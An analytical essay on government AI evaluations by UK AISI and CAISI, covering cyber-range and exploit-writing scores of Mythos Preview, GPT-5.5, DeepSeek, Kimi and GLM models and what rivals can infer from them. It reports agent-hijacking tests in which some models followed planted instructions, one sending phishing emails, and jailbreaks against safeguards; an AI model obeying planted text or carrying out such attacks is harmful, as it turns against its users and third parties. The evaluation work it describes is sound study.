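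The two Mythos Preview figures come from different checkpoints. UK AISI didn't explain the higher GPT-5.5 figure in its May post. Luck could easily account for it. If GPT-5.5 finished the range 20% of the time, ten attempts would produce one, two or three successes about 77% of the time. UK AISI may also have tested different versions, since OpenAI had supplied two. A competitor shouldn't take the rise from one to three as a sign that OpenAI had improved the model.

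Other figures differ because UK AISI changed the tasks or the computing budget, which it measures in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In April, it allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at an expert task. In July, when it compared open and closed models, it allowed 2.5 million and used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could include older models. Only eight of the 70 were expert tasks. A model could therefore have scored lower in July just because it had fewer tokens to work with.

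Another problem with the comparison was that, by May, the best models were close to full marks on the shorter tasks, so those tasks couldn't show which model was better. Six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more. Even with the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time.

Epoch AI thinks this helped hide a real gap. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including some newer and harder ones, and concluded that the version of Mythos Preview that partners had was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. CAISI's July scores for exploit writing support this. An analyst at OpenAI who had relied on UK AISI's April results might have thought the company had caught up when it was still behind in exploit development.

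### The value of an official result

A developer has commercial reasons to make a restricted model sound powerful. Some critics dismissed Anthropic's restrictions as a publicity move, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026). UK AISI doesn't sell models, so its results gave competitors a better reason to believe Anthropic. A week after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) that UK AISI's independent analysis "backs up Anthropic's claims".

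Anthropic used the results in the same way. In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said that UK AISI had found Mythos Preview to be the first model to solve both of its ranges. A competitor would learn more from the original post than from this summary, which leaves out how many attempts failed and the fact that the ranges have no active defenders. UK AISI had said that it couldn't be sure Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

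Private companies also tested Mythos Preview. The security company XBOW published its own comparison with GPT-5.5, in which Mythos Preview was clearly better at finding flaws, and Mozilla and other partners described their experiences with the model. Without UK AISI, competitors would still have had some independent evidence, though from companies that Anthropic had chosen to give access to.

### What the token curves reveal

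Besides final scores for The Last Ones, UK AISI published a chart of the average number of steps each model had completed against the tokens it had used, up to a limit of 100 million. A competitor can use this chart to estimate how many tokens each model needs to reach a given step of the attack, and to see whether using more tokens still helps near that limit.

According to METR (2026), one score is enough if such a curve flattens out and the budget was reasonable, but if the curve keeps rising steeply, the score means little without the budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected it to do better with more. A competitor should therefore treat the model's average of 22 steps as a minimum.

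On the shorter tasks, UK AISI found a rough rule, which it described in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026). Each time it doubled the token budget, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here b is the gain from each doubling and a sets the starting level. UK AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds around 5.4 percentage points. Going from 50 million to 100 million tokens would add another 5.4. The rule must eventually fail, since a success rate can't go above 100%.

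A rival could use a published chart to estimate b for a competitor's model and compare it with b for its own. If the competitor's is higher, the gap between the two models will widen as customers pay for longer runs. This matters because returns are generally rising. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), UK AISI reported that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, and that no model it tested had finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

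That general finding may be more useful to a developer than any one model's curve, because it suggests that a company with a weaker model can make up some of the difference by running it for longer. Similarly, when XBOW compared the two models on cost, it found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced results as good as or better than Mythos Preview's for less money.

A rival can also roughly estimate the cost of each successful attack. Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. If a full-length attempt with Opus costs $85, one with Mythos Preview would cost about $425. At 6 successes in 10, that's around $700 for each completed attack, and at 3 in 10 it's about $1,400. These are probably overestimates, because a successful attempt can stop before using its whole budget, but they're close enough for a company deciding what to charge.

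The curves cover only the computing that a model uses while it works. They don't show how much Anthropic or OpenAI spent on training, or why a model gets stuck. UK AISI warned in July that a model may stall because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going, and that the chart alone doesn't show which. For a model on general sale, a rival could also draw its own curve using public tasks. UK AISI found that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved results on public programming benchmarks by about 25%.

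### Have American rivals used the comparisons?

There isn't much public evidence that rivals have used these reports. The clearest example is in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that the model succeeded in one of ten attempts at The Last Ones, and added that the highest recorded result was three in ten. It didn't name the model that achieved this, but the figure matches UK AISI's April result for Mythos Preview. So OpenAI compared its own model with a government score for a competitor's restricted model. It may have got the figure directly from UK AISI, which was testing GPT-5.5 at the time, but the figure was also in the April post.

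In May, Anthropic used UK AISI's results to promote its own model. That isn't evidence that it had learned anything about OpenAI, though the results for GPT-5.5 were relevant to Anthropic's plans. Axios reported that Anthropic had expected its lead to last 6 to 18 months, and that testing of GPT-5.5 had put this in doubt.

Two days after that article, OpenAI began offering a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to people who defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) presented this as part of a contest with Anthropic and noted that one major test had put Mythos narrowly ahead. OpenAI had already started its programme of special access for defenders with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and it could have been responding to Anthropic's own announcement, so the timing alone does not show that it was responding to the government's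 comparison.

OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to UK AISI's April report, because it launched the model later that month, which left far too little time to plan and train it. At most, OpenAI could have used the report to decide how to present or restrict the model.

Outsiders have made more visible use of the figures. Epoch AI read values off UK AISI's charts and used them, with other benchmarks, to rank Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A rival's analysts could do the same and recover most of the values UK AISI had shown only as lines on a graph. But Epoch AI couldn't include the newer checkpoint's result on Cooling Tower because UK AISI hadn't published the average number of steps.

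Investors and other American developers, such as Google and Meta, might also care about such rankings, but there is no clear public example of any of them acting on them. Some may have done so without saying so, since a company has little reason to announce that it changed its plans after studying a competitor.

### Knowing that a level is reachable

A defender of publication can reply that none of this teaches a rival how to build a better model. UK AISI's reports on Mythos Preview contain nothing about its architecture, training data or training methods. UK AISI has pointed out that nobody can work out from a pass rate alone how much more a model could do with extra engineering, or how much each bit of effort would add. OpenAI could know that Anthropic's model had finished The Last Ones without knowing what had enabled it to.

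I think this is right but incomplete, because knowing what a competitor has achieved can still help a company choose what to work on. Suppose a developer is unsure whether a model can carry out a long attack without human help. It could spend months on research and learn only that its own approach doesn't work. Once the developer learns that another model has succeeded, it has good reason to keep trying, or to move people and computing power to the problem from less promising work.

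UK AISI's results could also help a rival choose which skill to improve. By May, GPT-5.5 was about level with Mythos Preview on the shorter tasks but finished The Last Ones half as often as the newer checkpoint. An OpenAI manager might have decided from this to work more on long, multi-step tasks and less on isolated puzzles. Given the token curves, the manager could also have left the model alone and given it a bigger token budget.

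It is less clear how much of this depended on the government. Anthropic had already said publicly that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws, and its competitors would have taken an interest without UK AISI's reports. The reports gave them more reason to believe the claim and showed how far ahead the model was. That would have mattered most to a company that suspected Anthropic of exaggerating.

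Other developers' models were already improving quickly. In February, before either model came out, UK AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. By late July, UK AISI and CAISI had reported that four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones. Some of their developers may have put more effort into long attacks after reading about Mythos Preview in April, but it's impossible to tell from the scores alone how much of the progress would have happened anyway.

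## What do profiles of Chinese models tell their developers and other states?

CAISI's reports give the developers of models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 a free outside audit, although anyone with enough computing power can test these models without a government's help. The reports also show everyone else how American models did on the same tests, so companies and governments in third countries can see which supplier leads in each subject, and at what price.

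CAISI published five of these reports between September 2025 and July 2026, the fifth jointly with UK AISI.

### DeepSeek's models in 2025

CAISI first evaluated three DeepSeek models: R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with academic institutions and other federal agencies. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called this the first comprehensive government comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models.

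The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. Its lead was much larger in hacking than in software engineering. In scores that CAISI published that December, the best American model solved about 22% more of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified than V3.1 did, and over 80% more of the tasks in each of two hacking benchmarks.

CAISI found that one American model, which Axios identified as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. This was bad news for DeepSeek, which had become known for its cheap models.

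CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants text in an email or document to make an agent that reads it do something its user never asked for. Agents based on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, followed such instructions 12 times as often on average as the leading American models. In one set of tests, V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of the hijacking attempts and the leading American model sent none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

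To measure censorship, CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Some of this was already slightly out of date. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* pointed out that CAISI hadn't tested DeepSeek's new V3.2.

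### Kimi K2 Thinking

In December 2025, CAISI judged that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
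| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

A buyer can learn more from this table than from CAISI's verdict. Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 at hacking and software, which involve long tasks with tools. But it beat Opus 4 in science and mathematics, and beat GPT-5 on one of the mathematics tests. It also beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, on every test in the table except Cybench.

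CAISI broke the censorship results down by language. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, about the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The figure was 7% in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic. A government in Latin America or the Middle East could find this breakdown more useful than a single average. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so readers can't compare these percentages with the earlier ones.

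### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI found in 2025 that developers' own scores tended to be optimistic on the software-engineering benchmark, according to Daily Security Review. In May 2026, CAISI compared DeepSeek's claims for V4 Pro with its own results. DeepSeek's figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old at the time. In CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

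| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No, though a few outsiders may have seen them | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
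| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |

V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points on each of the first three benchmarks, which DeepSeek's report left out. On the other three, V4 Pro was at most five points behind, and it was ahead in mathematics.

Public test questions may have got into DeepSeek's training data, by accident or otherwise, and raised its scores on the familiar benchmarks. That can't be the full explanation, because V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose tasks come from a public training site for hackers. DeepSeek may have published the results that looked best. It may also have put more work into mathematics and science than into hacking and abstract puzzles.

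V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI compared the models' costs only on tasks that both had solved. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model it found that was neither significantly weaker than V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per token.

The evaluation left PortBench out of the cost comparison because its method couldn't yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical trouble with the GPT-5.4 mini run. The comparison that shows V4 Pro's price advantage therefore omits two of the tests on which it did worst.

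The price comparison reversed between CAISI's two DeepSeek reports, seven months apart. The results aren't strictly comparable, because CAISI gave an average the first time and a range the second, but the change is still big for buyers who had ruled out DeepSeek on cost in 2025.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The company said the model was competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5 and substantially outperformed Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Independent tests gave these claims some support. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, and finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking at a 40% lower price.

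A week after Kimi K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI published a much less flattering assessment of its hacking skills. They used ExploitBench, which tests a model on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model gets credit for each step towards a working attack, from crashing the program, through reading and writing its memory, to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not reach the final step in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average.

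On The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

These results are consistent with Arena's, because the institutes tested only hacking, and a model can be excellent at building web pages and mediocre at breaking into browsers. Readers of the joint assessment would learn a good deal about what criminals could do with the weights, but little about whether Kimi K3 was worth the money as a coding assistant.

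The assessment was also limited. The institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, but had results from more tests for every other model. UK AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 more fully after Moonshot released the weights, but UK AISI's blog listed no such follow-up through the end of October.

### The free audit

Z.ai probably got the most thorough audit. In its July report, CAISI published test results for GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards. Z.ai had published no results of its own on any of the three.

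CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the American closed models.

The safeguards were less consistent. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a known jailbreak. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that had no malicious wording. Z.ai's engineers could infer that their model was reacting to a request's wording rather than its purpose.

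An attacker could learn the same thing from the report, but it wouldn't help much. CAISI noted that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its refusals anyway.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. Z.ai could have run similar tests, and perhaps had, but it would have had more trouble comparing GLM-5.2 with competitors' models on CAISI's private questions.

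The most useful part of the joint assessment for Moonshot was probably a chart showing how many ExploitBench tasks each model had taken to each stage of an attack. The company could see where its model stopped, and since the benchmark is public, it could rerun the tasks and read its own logs to find out why. DeepSeek couldn't do that with PortBench. It learned that V4 Pro was poor at rewriting software in another language, but not which programs the model had failed on or what had gone wrong.

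The audits also rank Chinese companies against one another. CAISI found GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro about equal on PortBench, with GLM-5.2 ahead at hacking. Two weeks after CAISI completed that assessment, the joint report put Kimi K3 ahead of both companies' earlier models on ExploitBench or the wider hacking trend.

The direct comparison was with GLM-5.2, which the institutes called the most capable open-weight model at hacking as of June. Officials in Beijing could use these results to learn which Chinese company was strongest without relying on the companies' own marketing.

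The developers and other states could also read the American models' scores. In the December 2025 report, these mostly saved them the work of testing, because GPT-5 and Opus 4 were on sale and other people could run the listed benchmarks. The GLM-5.2 report revealed more because it included Mythos Preview.

### Buyers and third countries

Most companies choosing a model care about price as well as ability, and in July 2026 UK AISI published figures on what several models cost to run. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On shorter hacking tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28.

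V4 Pro is probably so cheap on long runs because an agent rereads the same text repeatedly, and DeepSeek charges little for text its servers have already processed. In May, it charged about 1.5 cents per million tokens for such text, a fifth of OpenAI's price for GPT-5.4 mini. UK AISI based its figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so a buyer's real costs could differ. V4 Pro also got less far in the network than GLM-5.2 did, and a low price is worth less if the attempt fails.

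Governments have to decide whether to let people use these models at all, and the same evidence can support opposite policies. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that the United States should publish more tests of Chinese models and use the results to justify restrictions. It argues that without published evidence, a ban would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. It also predicts that joint assessments with allies would be harder for Beijing to dismiss as American protectionism.

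Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues instead that the UK shouldn't follow if Washington tightens its restrictions, because a ban would do the most harm to British firms that can't afford the largest American labs' fees. It cites an estimate that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Chatham House still values UK AISI's work, but as a source of credibility in governing powerful AI systems, wherever they come from.

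Readers can also draw conclusions that the reports don't support. Just Security writes that CAISI has found each new Chinese model to be more closely aligned with the Communist Party, in Mandarin, English and other languages. The figures for Kimi K2 Thinking don't fit that claim, because the model was about as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English.

CAISI's reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 included no censorship results, so a foreign ministry that wanted newer figures would have had trouble finding them. Khanna (2026) complained in an August letter to the Commerce Department that CAISI was no longer publishing these results. Some countries examine the models themselves. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, for instance, found that DeepSeek R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, according to Just Security.

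### Measurement and message

The Trump administration presented the first report as a victory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI put his statement near the top of its announcement.

CAISI's testers were more careful. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, they wrote that including a model in the report didn't imply that it was better than any other, and that their measurements had known "methodological limitations". The scores support Lutnick on hacking and, to a lesser extent, on software, but not on science and mathematics, where V3.1 did slightly better than Opus 4 in the table above.

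The harshest criticism came from people who work with open models. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report a political hit piece. He removes refusals from models, so he has a stake in the argument, but several of his objections are specific enough to check.

He complained that nobody outside CAISI could reproduce its private benchmarks. That is true, because CAISI withholds the tasks to keep them out of developers' training data. CAISI partly answered the complaint in its V4 Pro report, where it said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and hadn't picked them for their results. It had also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Outsiders still have to trust CAISI on PortBench, but they can rerun the public tests and see whether the results support the same conclusion.

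Hartford also wrote, incorrectly, that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models. Its comparison included gpt-oss, which is open, but left out others such as Llama and Mistral. His criticism about political bias was stronger. CAISI put its questions about China to both American and Chinese models, but he noted that it had no matching test of whether American models favour American views.

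His main point was that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights, and CAISI's announcement doesn't claim any. The security findings were about how easily other people could manipulate the models, which matters to a company building an agent but isn't the same as Chinese espionage. Someone who read only Lutnick's statement could easily have confused the two.

A more technical objection is that American and British testers may not get the best performance from unfamiliar Chinese models. UK AISI acknowledged in July that its setup probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it hadn't looked for settings that suited them. In Japan, GLM-5.3's average score rose more than tenfold after testers changed three settings, so AISI's underestimate may not have been slight.

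UK AISI checked one likely source of error by giving the models 20 times as many tokens for each of its shorter tasks and using its full set of 96. The open models still matched the same closed ones. As a precaution, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings for GLM-5.2 and Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, without which the scores were 5–10% lower.

This objection applies more strongly to the Kimi K3 assessment. The institutes tested a model hosted by someone else, and they didn't report reproducing any of Moonshot's published scores first. Better settings are unlikely to have closed a gap of 20 completed exploits to none, but that is less certain for the gap between step 17 and step 28.5.

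The later reports also read less like propaganda than the first. CAISI acknowledged that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American competitor on most tests, called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and described its security as mixed. An agency that only wanted to put buyers off Chinese models would have had little reason to publish these findings. The Kimi K3 report is also more credible because it carries UK AISI's name, and Britain has less to gain from American companies' sales.

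### Replies from China

Four days after the joint assessment came out, China's commerce ministry made a statement about American treatment of Chinese AI companies. The ministry was replying to American officials' accusation that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling American models, and to their threat of sanctions, rather than to the assessment.

China's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) rejects the accusation and says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It doesn't mention the assessment or dispute any of its scores. It gives its own view of the race, citing the "extremely short interval" between Chinese and American releases and Chinese successes in front-end coding, a skill in which Arena had ranked Kimi K3 above its American competitors. The ministry gives no figures for the interval, so its claim is hard to compare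 with CAISI's estimate of about eight months for V4 Pro.

In October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which looks at first like a more direct response. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot had seen the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rise steadily as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, and removed both.

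Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, in which the model gets a program's source code and a short hint and has to write an exploit that runs code of its choice. A version trained with the hacking data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released version.

Moonshot said it curbed its new model's hacking ability because it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It also said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Neither AsiaOne nor Maier reports that Moonshot mentioned the July assessment, and the timing isn't enough to connect the assessment to Moonshot's decision.

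The assessment's findings don't suggest an obvious connection either. The institutes had found Kimi K3 well behind the frontier, which by Moonshot's own rule would have been a reason to release it unchanged. Their finding that its safeguards didn't block hacking could have worried the company more, but Moonshot could also have been thinking about its own government. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws.

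Maier describes K3.1 Pro as substantially stronger than Kimi K3 at writing exploits, even without the hacking data. The 81% on Moonshot's test can't be compared with Kimi K3's 0 out of 41 on ExploitBench, because Moonshot's test covers different software and includes hints. But a defender who had concluded in July that Moonshot's open models couldn't write a complete exploit would have needed to reconsider by October.

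## How much does aggregation hide?

When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the best American models in July 2026, they gave the Chinese models' scores by name but averaged the American models' scores together. CAISI has also combined each model's results on many tests into one composite score, and UK AISI has published results without the models' names or as trend lines. A composite score hides a model's strengths and weaknesses, an average across models hides how they differ, and leaving out names hides whose model was tested. Readers can often work out the hidden details with some arithmetic or with figures published elsewhere.

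### One score for many tests

CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a composite score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. To calculate these, CAISI used a simple form of item response theory, a method developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. The model has an ability θ, the task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

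p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. It gave each of five subjects equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its subject, so that a subject with many questions wouldn't count more than the others.

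The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so that ratio is the same for every task. CAISI put the abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds and a 200-point lead means about three times.

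GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. It should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 61% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves one time in ten. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

The ratio applies to single tasks, not to benchmark averages. Suppose V4 Pro solves a third of a benchmark's tasks 99% of the time, a third 50% of the time, and a third 1% of the time. V4 Pro would average 50% and GPT-5.5 about 69%, which is only 2.2 times the odds. This is probably one reason the gaps on individual benchmarks look smaller than the composite implies. On CAISI's hacking puzzles, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro 32%, an odds ratio of about five.

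In this type of statistical model, a test-taker's estimated ability, θ, depends only on the weighted number of questions answered correctly. An AI model that is excellent at hacking and poor at mathematics can therefore get the same composite score as one with the opposite strengths. The formula also can't represent two models that are each better at different tasks, because a higher θ raises the predicted chance of success on every task.

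V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in mathematics and on FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems, where it got 74% against 72%. A reader who saw only the composite scores would expect Opus 4.6 to lead on every benchmark, because its composite of 999 gives it about three times V4 Pro's odds. CAISI printed the benchmark scores in the same table as the composites.

The composite hid very little about V4 Pro when read with the table beside it. But neither gave competitors results on individual tasks, like those US AISI published for o1 in 2024. The composites can also suggest differences that may not exist. GPT-5.4 mini's score of 749 is 51 points below V4 Pro's, but the combined margin of error is about 54.

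A rival can even learn something from a composite that it can't learn from ordinary scores. Suppose a company has a private task that V4 Pro, which anyone can download, solves 20% of the time. On CAISI's scale, the task's difficulty is then about 1,041, and the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 would solve it 78% of the time. The company could check this by buying access to GPT-5.5. But if CAISI published a composite for a model that outsiders couldn't use, they could still estimate its performance on tasks that nobody had given it.

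CAISI similarly estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. Such predictions would be much less reliable in subjects where the two models' relative strengths are unusual, such as mathematics, where V4 Pro is closer to GPT-5.5 than it is in the composite.

Even a single benchmark can combine several measures. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides each attack into 16 achievements in five successive tiers. The third tier is control of memory inside the JavaScript engine's protected area (the sandbox), and the fourth is control of memory outside it.

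An average over the 16 achievements would hide where each model gets stuck. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the third tier on 16 of the 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 reached it on 13. But Gemini never got further, while GPT-5.5 reached the fourth tier on two flaws and gained control of the program on one of them. A competitor deciding what to train its model on would find the results for each tier more useful than the average.

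### One average for several models

On the cyber range The Last Ones, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5 of 32 on average. They didn't say which models these were, or how many. If a developer has a model in the average and knows its own score, it can work out how the others did in total:

others' total = n × average − own score

Suppose the institutes reported that two models reached step 28.5 on average. Their scores would add up to 57. If one of the models was OpenAI's, and OpenAI knew that it had reached step 27 on average, OpenAI could work out that the other had reached step 30. If the institutes had rounded the average to the nearest tenth of a step, OpenAI's answer could be off by up to a tenth either way.

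OpenAI would have to get its own score from the institutes, because the range is private. That isn't a large obstacle, since OpenAI had already published UK AISI's result for GPT-5.5 in its system card.

An outsider has no score to subtract but can still work out limits on each model's average. No model can go past step 32, so if the pool had two models, neither averaged less than 25. The limits loosen as the pool grows. The institutes didn't publish the number of models, so every pool size in the table below is an assumption, as is the insider's score of 27.

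| Assumed number of models | What an outsider knows about each model | What a developer that scored 27 knows about the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Between 25 and 32 | The other scored 30 |
| 3 | Between 21.5 and 32 | They averaged 29.25, and each scored at least 26.5 |
| 4 | Between 18 and 32 | They averaged 29, and each scored at least 23 |
| 5 | Between 14.5 and 32 | They averaged about 28.9, and each scored at least 19.5 |

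There is some evidence that the pool had two models. The report's best success rates on the range were 6 and 7 in 10. If the two models with those rates made up the pool, they finished 13 of their 20 attempts, and the seven failures must have ended at step 22 on average to give the pool's average of 28.5 steps. That is plausible, because UK AISI's April figures for Mythos Preview imply that its failed attempts ended at about step 18, and the July models were probably stronger.

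Readers can also use the two success rates to recover much of what the average left out. They can see that the best two models were about equally reliable, because a difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be luck.

A pool can hide less than its number of models suggests. If two of three models belong to Anthropic, Anthropic can subtract their scores from the total and find the third exactly. The institutes also published three pooled results for the leading American models: the average step on the range, the ExploitBench score, and the number of complete exploits. If each result pooled the same two models from rival companies, either company could work out the other's result on all three.

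A later report could also reveal a single model's score. If the institutes added a third model to a pool of two and the average fell from 28.5 to 27, anyone could calculate that the new model had scored 24 (3 × 27 − 2 × 28.5).

### Which models were in the average?

Outsiders can also compare the pooled averages with scores others have published for named models. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. Two weeks before the joint assessment, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for its new models, had listed ExploitBench scores of 78% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, 74.2% for Mythos Preview, 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 47.9% for GPT-5.5 and 40% for Opus 4.8.

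The next table uses OpenAI's figures to calculate the average for several possible pools.

| Assumed pool | Average of OpenAI's figures |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview | 76.1% |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.8% |
| Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.2% |
| Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.9% |
| Those three and GPT-5.5 | 68.4% |
| Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | 61.1% |

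GPT-5.5 almost certainly wasn't in the pool. If it had been one of two models, the other would have needed to score more than 100%. If it had been one of four, the other three would have needed to average about 86%, well above any score in OpenAI's list.

The number of complete exploits supports the same conclusion. The institutes' leading models averaged 20 out of 41. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that on the public leaderboard in May, Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. Those two models would have averaged 11.5.

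Results from the range are less decisive. UK AISI had reported in May that Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With those results, the two models could have averaged 28.5 steps only if their failed attempts ended between steps 25 and 26 on average. That is possible but seems unlikely.

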